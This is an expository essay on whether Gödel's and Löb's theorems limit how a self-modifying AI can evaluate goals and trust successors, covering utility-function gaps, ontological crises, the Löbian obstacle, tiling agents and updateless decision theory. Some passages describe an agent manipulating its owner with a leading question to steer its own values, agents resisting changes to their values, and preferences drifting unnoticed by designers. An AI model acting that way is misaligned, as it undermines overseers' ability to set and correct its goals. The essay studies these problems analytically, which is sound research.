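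Tegmark's point about physics is harder to answer. He argues that a fully defined goal for the whole future would specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time, and that physics may not have a well-defined end of time. Most possible arrangements also contain no stars, planets or people, so nobody has any experience of how good they are. We could fill the gaps in a utility function by basing it on entropy or the total computing capacity of the universe, which would probably remain well defined however much an AI learned. But we have no reason to think that maximising either would leave any humans alive.

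A gap can also appear when every outcome has a value. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, De Blanc (2009) considered agents whose hypotheses about the world include all computable functions. He proved, under some further assumptions, that if such an agent's utility function has no upper or lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. For a simpler example, suppose an action leads to 2 cups with probability 1/2, 4 cups with probability 1/4, 8 cups with probability 1/8 and so on, and U0 is the number of cups. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the sum grows without end. If two actions have sums like this, the agent can't compare them by their expected values, even though it knows the value of every outcome. More axioms wouldn't help, because the sum has no finite value to prove.

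*Ontological Crisis*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes several things that might happen to an AI when its model of the world changes. It might keep pursuing its old preferences, which could be catastrophic. It might lose its ability to understand the world and become harmless, or it might revise its preferences in a way its designers fail to notice. These are all worries about what the agent will end up valuing.

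### The argument in premises

Someone who knows Gödel's theorems may see incompleteness in such cases. The argument below is a reconstruction, since no one seems to have stated it explicitly in the discussions of ontological crises. Tegmark doesn't mention Gödel, and neither did the people who discussed his essay online. LessWrong lists posts on ontological crises from 2009 to 2025, and none has Gödel's name in its title. Since 2023, some forum users have appealed to Gödel in arguments about AI goals.

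The closest published worry is about how an agent can reason safely about its successors, which is a problem even if its utility function has no gaps. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, discuss an agent that has to reason about its own behaviour or about a more powerful version of itself. They cite the halting problem and Gödel's theorems, among other results, as evidence that a formal system can reason about itself only to a limited extent, and that giving it too much of this ability quickly makes it inconsistent.

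The argument about gaps can be put like this:

1. The current utility function, U0, gives no usable value to some state s.
2. A possible successor has a utility function, U1, that does give s a value.
3. The agent has to decide whether to take an action that leads to s, and it judges its options by U0.
4. This resembles what happens in logic, where a theory F may be unable to settle a sentence that a stronger theory, F+, can settle.
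5. By Gödel's first theorem, every consistent, effectively axiomatised theory with enough arithmetic leaves some sentence unsettled, and adding axioms in a way that a machine can follow never removes the problem.
6. Therefore no agent that can reason about arithmetic can assess all its own modifications from within, however many times it has already improved itself.

The first three premises fit the pottery agent, with the paperclip world as s. Premise 5 is a theorem about sentences, and it supports a conclusion about utilities only if the resemblance in premise 4 is close enough. Two small cases show when it is.

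### A table with no entry for c

Suppose U0 is a table that gives state a the value 3 and state b the value 5, and has no entry for state c. The agent can build either of two successors. The first uses the same table with 9 added for c, and the second uses it with −9 added for c. Both tables extend U0, because they agree with it about a and b. If all three states are available, the first successor will choose c and the second will choose b.

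The agent can't tell from its table which successor is better at c, but this involves no unprovable truth. The agent can read the whole table, and the table's two entries define U0 completely. The sentences "U0 gives c the value 9" and "U0 gives c the value −9" are both false. The agent can refute them by checking that the table has no entry for c, so neither sentence is independent of its axioms.

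Gödel's theorem also doesn't apply to a theory that only describes this table, because such a theory contains too little arithmetic. Even if the agent also had all of set theory, it would still find no entry at c.

A defender of the argument could reply that new axioms are also a matter of choice. Quanta Magazine's *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean* (2026) explains that adding one axiom may let us prove an undecidable statement, while adding another may let us disprove it, so its truth can seem to depend on our choice. The two extended theories do look rather like the two successors, which start from the same table and fill the gap in opposite ways.

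But for many independent sentences, one of the choices is wrong. Peano arithmetic (PA) can't prove Goodstein's theorem, which says that every Goodstein sequence eventually reaches 0. We could add either the theorem or its negation to PA as an axiom without producing a contradiction. But someone who added the negation would falsely believe that at least one Goodstein sequence never reaches 0. Neither successor of the table agent makes a mistake like that, because writing either 9 or −9 at c contradicts no fact about U0.

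### A ticket on an unprovable sentence

Now suppose that the agent reasons in PA and can buy a ticket. Its utility function, U0, assigns 1 to owning the ticket if Goodstein's theorem is true and 0 otherwise, and assigns 0.6 to not buying it. The theorem is true, so the ticket is worth 1 and the agent should buy it. But the agent can't prove in PA that the ticket is worth 1, because that would also prove Goodstein's theorem, which PA can't prove. It can't prove that the ticket is worth 0 either, since PA doesn't prove false sentences of arithmetic.

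A successor that uses ordinary set theory can prove the theorem and will buy the ticket. Its utility function is still U0, and it differs from the original agent only in being able to work out a value that U0 already assigned. Measured by U0, replacing the original agent with this successor gains 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

The original agent can't prove that the replacement is worth making. It can prove in PA that the successor will buy the ticket, because that only requires checking that a certain proof exists in set theory. But whether buying is a good idea depends on whether Goodstein's theorem is true. The agent might accept the replacement because it trusts set theory, but justifying that trust is the separate problem of how an agent can know that a stronger successor proves only truths. It might also judge the theorem probable and buy the ticket without any proof.

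Here, incompleteness limits what the agent can prove about a modification to itself. But the limit would exist even if the agent couldn't modify itself, since it would still have to decide whether to buy the ticket. It could also get help without changing its own program, for example by asking a mathematician it trusts.

A ticket on the continuum hypothesis would be less straightforward, because that sentence may not have a truth value. If U0 assigns the ticket 1 when the sentence is true and 0 otherwise, the ticket is worth 0 if the sentence has no truth value. If U0 assigns 0 only when the sentence is false, the ticket may have no value, leaving the agent's table incomplete again. Even then, Gödel's incompleteness theorems wouldn't explain the gap. Mathematicians know that the continuum hypothesis is independent of ZFC because Gödel and Paul Cohen built models of set theory, in work separate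 from those theorems.

### The same function or a different one

When a successor can value a state that the original agent can't, the two cases suggest asking whether the successor computes the same utility function as the original or a different one.

If it computes the same function, the original agent lacked knowledge. The state already had a value, but the agent didn't have the axioms, time, memory or facts it needed to find it. Incompleteness is one possible cause among several. For example, a chess computer that can't evaluate a position, but could with a thousand times more memory, is limited by its memory rather than by incompleteness.

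If the successor computes a different function, it has adopted a new view of what the state is worth. The original agent may have known everything about the state and about its own utility function, and its axioms may have settled every relevant sentence, so Gödel's theorems don't explain why the value was missing.

We can tell which kind of gap an agent has by imagining two successors that know every fact about the world and every truth of mathematics. If both still use U0, they must agree that the Goodstein ticket is worth 1. The successors that assign 9 and −9 to c will still disagree about c, even with all this knowledge.

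| | State c in the table | Ticket on Goodstein's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Value under U0 | None | 1 |
| What the agent can prove | That U0 has no value there | Neither that the value is 1 nor that it is 0 |
| Two all-knowing successors that extend U0 | Can disagree | Must agree |
| What would fill the gap | A decision about what c is worth | A proof from stronger, true axioms |

The argument from Gödel uses both meanings of a missing value. In the pottery example, premise 1 is that U0 has no value at s, but premise 5 is about sentences that a theory can't prove. If "no usable value" means an undefined value throughout, the conclusion is false, because some utility functions are defined at every state. For example, a utility function that counts the paperclips in a finite world has a value for every such world, and an agent with that function may be able to do as much arithmetic as we like.

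If the phrase means an unprovable value throughout the argument, something close to the conclusion is true. Suppose the paperclip counter reasons in F, and someone builds a machine that, like the kiln's controller, searches for a contradiction in F, and that makes one paperclip if it finds one. If F is consistent, the agent can't prove in F that the machine will make none. The same method works against any agent whose utility depends on what such machines do, including each stronger successor if someone builds a machine that searches for contradictions in its axioms. So there will always be some future whose value the agent can't prove. This is much weaker than saying the agent can't assess the future at all, and it doesn't mean a successor would value the future differently.

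The pottery agent is also a poor match for the comparison with F and F+. F+ keeps every theorem of F and adds more, but U1, which counts paperclips, doesn't keep U0's values. In a world with five paperclips and one 0.3-litre cup, U0 gives 0.3 and U1 gives 5. The successor has filled the gap by discarding U0, even for states where U0 already gave a value.

Ontological crises can fall on either side of this division. Modern physics still has a concept of temperature, and the agent with the temperature goal can find out how it relates to the old concept. Much of that agent's problem is therefore a lack of knowledge. But some quantum states, like the middle square of the corridor, may fit the old concept in more than one way, and further discoveries may not show which way is right. One participant in the discussion of Tegmark's essay thought this was the usual result, with several reasonable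 ways to reinterpret the goal and nothing forcing the agent to choose a particular one.

### Proving the Gödel sentence of a smarter self

An agent's goal can also be about incompleteness. *General purpose intelligence*, by Stuart Armstrong, argues that agents of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal, and lists some exceptions. One is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel sentence of a more intelligent version of itself. Armstrong regards this goal as mathematically incompatible with changes in intelligence.

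Suppose the agent reasons in F and would reason in a stronger, consistent theory, F+, if it were more intelligent. Its goal is then to prove the Gödel sentence of F+. F+ can't prove that sentence, so F, which proves less, can't either. If the agent becomes more intelligent and starts to reason in F+, an even more intelligent version of it would reason in a still stronger theory, F++. Its goal is now to prove the Gödel sentence of F++, which F+ can't prove. The same thing will happen after every further improvement.

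Gödel's theorem does impose this limit, but the agent can still assign the result a value. A utility function that gives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing is defined in every state, and it always equals 0.

The goal becomes achievable if it refers permanently to F+, the theory the agent would use after its first improvement. An agent that later reasoned in F++ could prove the Gödel sentence of F+ if F++ included the consistency of F+ as an axiom. The original agent would then have a good reason to become more intelligent, and to improve one step beyond the version of itself that uses F+.

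Armstrong's claim excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use. One of his examples is a goal that takes the agent five years to check each time. That goal has infeasible values, and an agent with it would function badly even if its axioms settled every question it asked.

### Goals that fix their own extension

A defender of the argument has a good reply to the case of the table. Few designers would give an agent just a list of scores, and a more realistic goal could include a rule for states that nobody has scored yet. With such a rule, an unscored state already has a value, and a successor that works it out is still using the same utility function. The gap is then in the agent's knowledge rather than its values, so Gödel's theorems could be relevant.

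De Blanc suggests something like this at the end of his paper. A programmer could give utilities to only some of the states in a model and have the agent generalise to the rest. Suppose a is a world with one cup, b has two and c has three. If the rule is to extend the scores of 3 and 5 in a straight line, c is worth 7, so the successors with 9 and −9 are both wrong. If the rule is to copy the nearest state with a score, c is worth 5. Either rule would give c a value, but it has to be part of the goal already. An agent that has only the two scores can't work out from them which rule it should have had.

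Another rule would score a state by how the agent's old instruments and model would have classified it. For example, a thermometer still shows a number after its owner learns quantum physics, so the agent could keep using its readings. This rule works well for ordinary rooms but badly for the strange arrangements of matter Tegmark had in mind, most of which contain no working thermometer.

More ambitious proposals refer to human judgement. The goal might be whatever the agent's owner would approve of, or whatever people would want if they knew more and had longer to think. In one proposal, designers give the agent a mathematical description of a human mind and tell it to maximise whatever function that mind would write down, given enough time and resources. The agent's utility function is then the output of a very long computation. The agent could be unable to prove what that output will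 be, just as it can be unable to prove that a kiln's controller never shuts the kiln down.

This reply is right about goals of this kind, but it helps the argument from Gödel less than it first seems to. The agent can't run centuries of simulated human thought before each decision, so it would probably run out of time long before it reached a question its axioms couldn't settle. The computation might also never finish, or it might reach different conclusions depending on the order in which the simulated person hears the arguments. If the goal doesn't cover those cases, the state has no value, for the same reason that c has none.

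People's reactions to evidence that they are physical systems give some reason to expect disagreement. Some conclude that free will was a confusion, others revise their idea of it, and others deny that they are physical systems. They may have started with similar moral views, in which people are responsible for what they freely choose. There is no agreed test for which of them has carried those views over correctly, so a rule based on what people would conclude may have to specify which people.

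Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent learning its goal can't begin with no values, because it would then have no motivation to do anything, including learn. But most values would lead it to resist any further change to them. If it has to act while it is still learning, its current values will also affect how it learns, and it may steer the process towards the values it prefers.

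Suppose that the table agent has to ask its owner what c is worth, and its goal gives c whatever score the owner states. A neutral question would get the answer 9 with probability 0.2 and −9 with probability 0.8. A leading question would get the answer 9 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. After hearing the answer, the agent can choose c or settle for b, which is worth 5. It will choose c if the answer is 9, and b if the answer is −9. The two questions are therefore worth

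- neutral: 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8
- leading: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6

The agent asks the leading question because its goal rewards a high score from the owner. The goal gives c a value whichever question the agent asks, but the agent largely decides what that value will be.

The designer could instead define the value of c as the answer the owner would have given to the neutral question, whatever the agent asks. No question can then be worth more than 5.8, which is what the agent gets if it knows that answer before choosing, so the agent has no reason to ask a leading question. This definition works only if the owner would have given a definite answer. They probably would for a choice between familiar kinds of pottery, but for a world unlike anything they have thought about, their answer may depend on how someone explains it to them, and the designer would have to decide which explanation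 counts as neutral.

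## Where incompleteness does bind: trusting a successor's proofs

An agent whose utility function has no gaps can still fail to approve a good rewrite. Gödel's second theorem is the reason in one important case, when the agent acts only on what it can prove and wants to hand over to a successor that works the same way. The Gödel machine can have this problem even if it keeps the same goal, because it may want to rewrite its verifier, the program that checks its proofs.

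### The dispute of 2004

In October 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked a mailing list how a Gödel machine could ever switch to a new verifier. He wrote in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity* (2004) that the machine would apparently have to prove that every sentence the new verifier accepts is true.

Two participants thought this was asking too much. Ben Goertzel suggested that the machine only had to prove that P is true or that the old verifier would have accepted it too. Wei Dai said that a new theorem prover is meant to be faster, so the machine only has to prove that it proves the same theorems as the old one. That may be easy if the new program differs only in storing results that the old one would recompute, because the machine can then compare the two programs without checking whether any of the theorems are true.

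Yudkowsky replied that a Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite increases expected utility, and that doing the same thing faster isn't always an improvement. If the machine's ordinary program keeps pressing a button that gives it the equivalent of an electric shock, doubling the program's speed would double the shocks. A faster verifier is an improvement only if it is good to act on what it accepts, so the machine needs some assumption that its verifier works.

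Yudkowsky considered giving the verifier its own test, under which a new verifier could accept only what the old one would have accepted. But the machine would then have fixed parts it could never rewrite, contrary to Schmidhuber's claim that it can rewrite everything. Wei Dai answered that the designer could get the same result by choosing the axioms carefully. Yudkowsky then asked which axioms would do this, since he knew of no formal system for proving facts about the expected utility of a theorem prover.

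Wei Dai's test is good enough for a verifier that does the same job faster. It doesn't work for the change that interested Yudkowsky most, an AI deciding whether to replace classical mathematics with intuitionistic mathematics, which doesn't assume that every sentence is either true or false. The two verifiers would accept different proofs, so the AI would need some other reason to trust the new one.

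### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb published the relevant theorem in 1955. Let F be a theory with enough arithmetic for Gödel's second theorem, and write Prov(P) for "F has a proof of P". Löb's theorem is:

If F proves "if Prov(P), then P", then F proves P.

A consistent F cannot prove "if Prov(P), then P" for every sentence P, even though this only means that F's proofs are reliable. By Löb's theorem, F can prove it only for the sentences that it already proves. If F proved it for every P, F would therefore prove every sentence, including false ones.

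To see why, suppose F proves "if Prov(P), then P" for some particular P.

1. The lemma that produces Gödel's sentence also supplies a sentence L for which F proves: L if and only if (if Prov(L), then P).
2. Suppose F has a proof of L. By step 1, F also has a proof of "if Prov(L), then P".
3. F can check its own proof of L, so it has a proof of Prov(L) as well. Combining this with the proof in step 2 gives a proof of P.
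4. F has enough arithmetic to carry out steps 2 and 3, so F proves: if Prov(L), then Prov(P).
5. We assumed that F proves "if Prov(P), then P". F therefore proves: if Prov(L), then P.
6. By step 1, the sentence in step 5 is equivalent to L, so F proves L.
7. F can check that proof, so it proves Prov(L). By step 5, it proves P.

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem if we let P be "0 = 1". The sentence "if F proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to Cons(F), the statement that F is consistent. By Löb's theorem, F can prove Cons(F) only if F proves 0 = 1.

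### How the theorem blocks a safe rewrite

Suppose the pottery agent's U0 is now the number of cups on its shelves at the end of the year, so every outcome has a value. The agent reasons in F and wants to build a faster successor that also reasons in F. Call an action safe if it leads to at least as many cups as leaving the pottery shut. The successor will take an action only if it finds a proof in F that the action is safe. The parent would like to approve it by the following argument:

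1. From the successor's program, the parent proves in F: for every action a, if the successor does a, then F proves that a is safe.
2. The parent wants to conclude: for every action a, if the successor does a, then a is safe.
3. The obvious way to get from the first line to the second is a trust principle: for every action a, if F proves that a is safe, then a is safe.
4. Suppose F proved this principle. It would then prove it for the action of smashing every cup, and by Löb's theorem, F would prove that smashing every cup is safe.
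5. F contains enough facts about the pottery to prove that smashing every cup is not safe. F would therefore be inconsistent.

If F is consistent, it doesn't prove the trust principle, so the parent can't approve the successor in this way. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes this difficulty, called the Löbian obstacle. The paper calls an agent "tiling" if it will approve a very similar agent, which will approve another in turn, like a repeated tile.

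Once the successor has found a proof that firing the kiln at noon is safe, the parent can read the proof and reach the same conclusion. The parent might also be able to prove that the successor is harmless for an unrelated reason, such as that it cannot reach the shelves. The parent lacks only a guarantee, given in advance, that everything the successor might prove is true.

A commenter in a later forum thread, *AI reflection problem*, argues that Wei Dai's proposal meets the same obstacle if the agent must also copy its rule for approving changes. Suppose the agent accepts any change that F proves to be good on the assumption that F is consistent. It can then approve a faster copy of its theorem prover. But it is in effect reasoning in F + Cons(F), which is F plus the axiom that F is consistent. To approve a successor with the same rule, it would need the trust principle for F + Cons(F),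 and Löb's theorem applies to that theory too.

Fallenstein and Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found a further problem for the Gödel machine. The machine must prove that switching to a rewrite is strictly better than keeping its current program. If its axioms were inconsistent, its verifier might later accept a proof in favour of any program, including, by luck, the best one possible. The machine can't prove that its axioms are consistent, so it can't rule out that keeping its current program would lead it to the best one in this way. The usual justification therefore fails even for a simple improvement, although the machine may still find a different proof for a particular rewrite.

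### A successor with one more axiom

A successor can also use stronger axioms than its parent, and this case best supports the claim that incompleteness limits an agent's view of its own future. Suppose the parent can accept a ticket that pays 1 if F is consistent and 0 if it isn't, or refuse it and get 0.6. F is consistent, so the ticket is worth 1, but the parent can't prove this in F, as with the kiln whose controller searched for a contradiction in F.

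One possible successor reasons in F + Cons(F). It can prove that the ticket pays 1, so it buys the ticket. Another reasons in F plus the opposite axiom, that F is inconsistent. Gödel's second theorem implies that F can't refute this axiom, so the second successor's theory is also consistent. This successor proves that the ticket pays 0, so it takes 0.6 instead. Both successors use U0 and have consistent axioms, but only the first is right about the ticket.

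The parent can't prove in F that the first successor's axioms are sound. If they are sound, Cons(F) is true, so a proof of their soundness would also give a proof of Cons(F). Someone who already trusts F should readily accept Cons(F), because a theory that proves only truths can't prove a contradiction. But an agent that acts only on proofs in F can't use that argument.

The utility function does not contribute to this difficulty. In the model that Fallenstein and Soares use, expected utility is a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of observation and action. The agent needs a definition of this function but never has to calculate its values.

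### Weaker theories, and an endless chain

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss one remedy in which each successor reasons in a weaker theory than its parent. Let F0 be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let F1 be F0 plus the trust principle for F0, that whatever F0 proves is true. F2 adds the trust principle for F1, and so on. An agent that reasons in F7 can approve a successor that reasons in F6, which can approve one that reasons in F5. After seven rewrites, the agent reasons in F0 and can't approve another successor this way.

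We could start with F1000, but the agent would still lose some mathematical ability with each rewrite. For example, F1 proves that F0 is consistent, but F0 doesn't. Each successor might be faster and have more memory than its parent, yet be unable to settle a ticket that its parent could. Combining all the theories F0, F1, F2 and so on doesn't help for long. An agent that used the combination would have to choose one theory from the list for its successor, perhaps F1000000, and later successors would move down the list from there.

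The 2013 draft also describes the opposite order, in which each theory has a trust principle for the next one up. The simple version is inconsistent. F0 can prove that raising every index by one turns any of its own proofs into a proof in F1. Its trust in F1's proofs would then extend to its own, and by Löb's theorem it would prove everything.

To prevent this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff apply the trust principle at step n only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in some stronger theory. If the agent starts from Peano arithmetic, the stronger theory can be ordinary set theory. The agent can check the condition for each number separately but can't prove it for all numbers, so it can't raise every index at once. But these axioms also let the agent prove that the condition fails for some number, and therefore that set theory is inconsistent. The agent would then bet against the consistency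 of the axioms behind most of modern mathematics.

Another method in the draft adds an unspecified number, k, to the theory. When a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, its parent may conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps, provided k is above zero. From outside the system, we can take k to be as large as we like, so the agent never has to stop trusting its successors. But it isn't clear what the agent itself should believe about k.

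Fallenstein and Soares find a 2013 result by Benja Fallenstein more promising. The result is that there is an endless sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is right about one limited class of sentences. A sentence in this class states that some claim about time t is true for every t, where a computer can check the claim for any given t. One such claim is "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". An agent that moves along this sequence can approve any number of successors, and none of its theories proves anything false.

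Comparisons of utility can also be put in this limited form. Suppose utility arrives in instalments, later instalments count for less, and an algorithm can calculate every instalment and discount exactly. Fallenstein and Soares show that "this action is worth at least as much as the default" is then equivalent to a sentence of this form. The method doesn't cover agents with uncomputable utilities, and in 2014 they still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

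### The button that nobody presses

It would be simpler to give F the trust principle for its own proofs as a new axiom. We can write down such a theory, but by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares explain why with an example that doesn't depend on formal logic.

An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. Each day, it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in the same situation the next day. The agent reasons that if it waits, then tomorrow it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed later anyway. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it is fine to wait. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button.

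Suppose pressing is worth 1 and never pressing is worth 0. Waiting is worth whatever the agent's choice tomorrow is worth, and the agent accepts that this choice will be at least as good as pressing. Waiting therefore seems to be worth at least 1 every day, although its real value is 0. If a press were worth 10% less for each day of delay, waiting could be worth at most 0.9, and the agent would have a good reason to press at once. But this would not repair the axiom, because a theory that contains the trust principle for itself proves every sentence, including "waiting is worth 1".

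An agent that uses ZFC without the extra axiom can't show that its future self will choose well, so it can't justify waiting. If pressing the button is its default action, it presses it. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as what keeps an agent using ZFC from postponing forever. A good remedy has to let the agent approve safe rewrites but not endless waiting.

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't automatically achieve this. The forum post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes a system, proposed by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2013, that can make statements about its own probabilities. If it gives a sentence a probability of 0.7, it can be certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, or within any narrower range around 0.7, but it can't always be certain of the exact figure. Fallenstein later showed that an agent based on this system can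 postpone an action in almost the same way as one that uses proofs.

### Trust without prediction

A successor that is more intelligent than its parent will probably do things the parent could not have predicted. If the parent could predict every action, it might avoid the whole problem by checking each one and approving the successor if all were safe, but it would have to do all of the successor's thinking in advance.

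Yudkowsky and Herreshoff exclude this solution with the Vingean principle, named after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, the parent should be able to trust its successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. The parent may prove that every action the successor could take has some property, such as coming with a valid proof, but it may not rely on a list of those actions. Similarly, people can expect a strong chess program to win without being able to predict its moves. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* (2015) also covers how to reason reliably about a more intelligent successor.

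One objection is that a self-modifying agent could restrict itself to successors that are easy to analyse, since programmers prove useful facts about complicated programs despite Rice's theorem. For example, the agent could sort the states of the world into a limited number of groups and check every possible move between them.

This would work for a successor whose design the parent understands. It helps less if the successor will design another agent using methods the parent lacks, and that agent will design yet another. The parent would have to argue that its successor approves only safe designs, that those designs approve only safe designs, and so on. That argument requires some general trust in the successors' reasoning, so the Löbian obstacle applies again. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that self-modifying agents can't verify anything, but weaker when there will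 be many generations of increasingly capable agents.

### Tiling with expected utility

The 2013 draft left the problem largely unsolved for agents that reason with probabilities. A valid proof stays valid when the agent learns something new, but a high probability may fall, so a successor with more information may reject a plan that its parent had good reason to approve. However, Stuart Armstrong noted the same year that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use this to prove tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility, though they describe their results as mathematical sketches.

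Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it knew which situation it would be in. This removes a common reason for agents to modify themselves. The pottery agent had to rewrite its goal before the clay supplier would trust its promise, but a UDT agent would keep the promise without a rewrite because that policy leads to more cups.

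The simplest theorem is about a version called UDT 1.1, which chooses its responses to all possible observations in one calculation. Demski and colleagues assume that an agent's reward depends only on what it does, not on how its program is written. For any policy that involves self-modification, another behaves the same way without it and is worth just as much. So the agent never has a reason to prefer self-modification. But because this agent chooses all its responses in advance, it never has to trust a later self whose decisions it doesn't know.

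UDT 1.0 is closer to the Vingean principle because it chooses a response only to its current observation and may be uncertain about its other responses. As a result, its responses can be poorly coordinated. Suppose the agent has to choose a red or green button on two occasions and can tell which occasion it is. It gets $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it gives a probability of 0.8 to choosing red on the other occasion, the expected payoff is 0.8 × $5 = $4 for red and 0.2 × $10 = $2 for green. It chooses red, though choosing green both times would have been better. The agent therefore has a reason to modify itself, so any tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to assume that such situations don't arise.

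The main theorem in *Understanding Trust* makes five assumptions:

- Each self-modification fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation and can't force any further self-modification.
- Forcing a response is worth the same to the agent as giving that response without being forced.
- Suppose the agent knows only that one of its responses will belong to the best pair. It expects to do at least as well as if it could name the whole pair.
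- The agent is certain that its best response to one observation, considered alone, also belongs to the best pair.
- The agent is certain that it chooses by UDT 1.0, but it doesn't have to know which actions this will produce.

From these assumptions, Demski and colleagues prove that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Forcing a response can't be worth more than the best pair of responses, and the agent expects to do as well as that pair if it leaves its later choice alone. It can therefore trust a choice it hasn't predicted.

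The weakest point is the third assumption, which Demski and colleagues call Faith in Joint Argmax. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. It also serves much the same purpose as the trust principle in the pottery agent's argument. Löb's theorem stops a consistent theory from proving that all its own proofs are reliable, while here the agent's confidence in its later choices is assumed. The tiling theorem shows that this confidence is enough for tiling, but not how a realistic agent could acquire it.

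The theorem also covers only self-modifications that fix one response in advance. It doesn't cover replacing F with F + Cons(F) or switching to a faster way of reasoning. It assumes that every option has an expected utility, so it doesn't apply to an agent with undefined values. Demski and colleagues hope to make the results more realistic with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before proving them, but they don't yet have a tiling theorem based on it.

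A follow-up manuscript without named authors, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the third assumption by letting the agent underestimate its later choice by up to ε. With the other assumptions unchanged, a self-modifying action can then seem better than the best alternative by at most ε, because the error doesn't grow as it passes through the proof. The manuscript also argues that the average size of the error falls to zero if the agent learns from repeated experience. One version of the results also assumes that the agent treats its responses to different observations as independent, and another requires the agent to keep exploring its environment.

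Even if these proofs are correct, a falling average error is a weak guarantee for decisions that the agent can't undo. Suppose the agent wrongly prefers a self-modification in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. This happens only 20 times in the first million rounds, and the average error goes to zero, but the mistakes never stop. Any one of them could replace the agent with something much worse.

### Agents that do not wait for proof

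One reply in the discussion, by Michael Roy Ames (2004), questioned whether any of this matters outside formal systems. He pointed out that people act despite a reasonable level of doubt and test their ideas against the world. An AI could do the same, as the Darwin Gödel Machine later did.

Yudkowsky accepted in 2013 that realistic AI would not work like the agents in the draft. He studied proofs because small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of a catastrophic error, the chance of making 1,000 rewrites without a catastrophe is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To keep the total risk over a million rewrites below 1%, the risk of each would have to be about one in a hundred million, which ordinary testing can hardly measure. Proofs from true axioms don't add a new risk at each step, and much of an AI's self-modification would happen inside a computer chip,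 which is predictable enough for proofs to be useful.

This is a good argument for using proofs where they are available, but it makes proof look safer than it is. If an axiom about the hardware is false, or if "safe" is defined wrongly, every rewrite can share the same fault. The risks of tested rewrites may also not be independent, because a later version can find and repair an earlier mistake if it wasn't catastrophic.

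More broadly, someone commenting on the draft argued that so many designs for advanced AI are possible that work on any one of them is unlikely to be relevant, and that one could just as well study a national economy as a self-improving system. Yudkowsky compared the work to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. Such a description is far from a working chess program, but someone who can't give it probably doesn't understand the problem well enough to write one. The comparison is a reasonable defence of early research, but it doesn't show that real systems will encounter the Löbian obstacle.

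If an agent can act on probabilities, Löb's theorem no longer stops it from adopting a stronger successor. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.99 to F being consistent. Letting the successor that reasons in F + Cons(F) buy the ticket then has an expected value of 0.99, compared with 0.6 for refusing. The agent still can't get this confidence from a proof in F. It has to rely on other evidence, such as the long record of mathematicians using F without finding a contradiction, and it could be mistaken.

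The obstacle also remains for any part of the system that does use proofs, such as a formally verified program that checks updates before installing them. Limiting the length of proofs isn't enough to avoid it, because Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents that can only use proofs up to a certain length.

An agent that acts on probabilities still needs to know how much to trust its successors. If the agent with the button is 99.9% sure that its future self will press it, waiting is worth 0.999 and pressing now is worth 1, so it presses now. But with the same doubt, it would also do a job worth 1 itself today rather than leave it to a successor whose work would be worth 1.0005, because 0.999 × 1.0005 is slightly less than 1. More trust would let it hand over the job, but with complete trust it would again have no reason to press the button today.

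## Choosing when a value is unknown, unprovable or absent

An agent that acts on probabilities can choose between two options without proving what either is worth. Suppose S is a sentence that the agent's axioms, F, neither prove nor refute. A risky act pays 10 if S is true and 0 if S is false, while a safe act pays 4. Let p be the agent's credence in S, which is the probability it gives to S being true. The risky act then has an expected value of

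p × 10 + (1 − p) × 0 = 10p

so the agent should take the risk if p is above 0.4. It needs a credence in S, but no proof.

Some choices don't need a credence either. If the risky act yielded 5 when S was false, it would beat the safe act in both cases, and F could prove this without proving or disproving S.

The agent still expects less when it doesn't know whether S is true. If p is 0.5, it takes the risk and expects 5. If it could learn the truth first, it would take the risk when S was true and the certain 4 when S was false, so it would expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 2 to learn the answer, whether from a mathematician or from a successor whose stronger axioms it trusts.

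### Where the credence comes from

The ordinary rules of probability don't tell the agent how to arrive at p, and for many other sentences they require too much. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that, as a result, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before doing the calculation. The rules don't allow for logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts the agent hasn't yet settled by proof or calculation.

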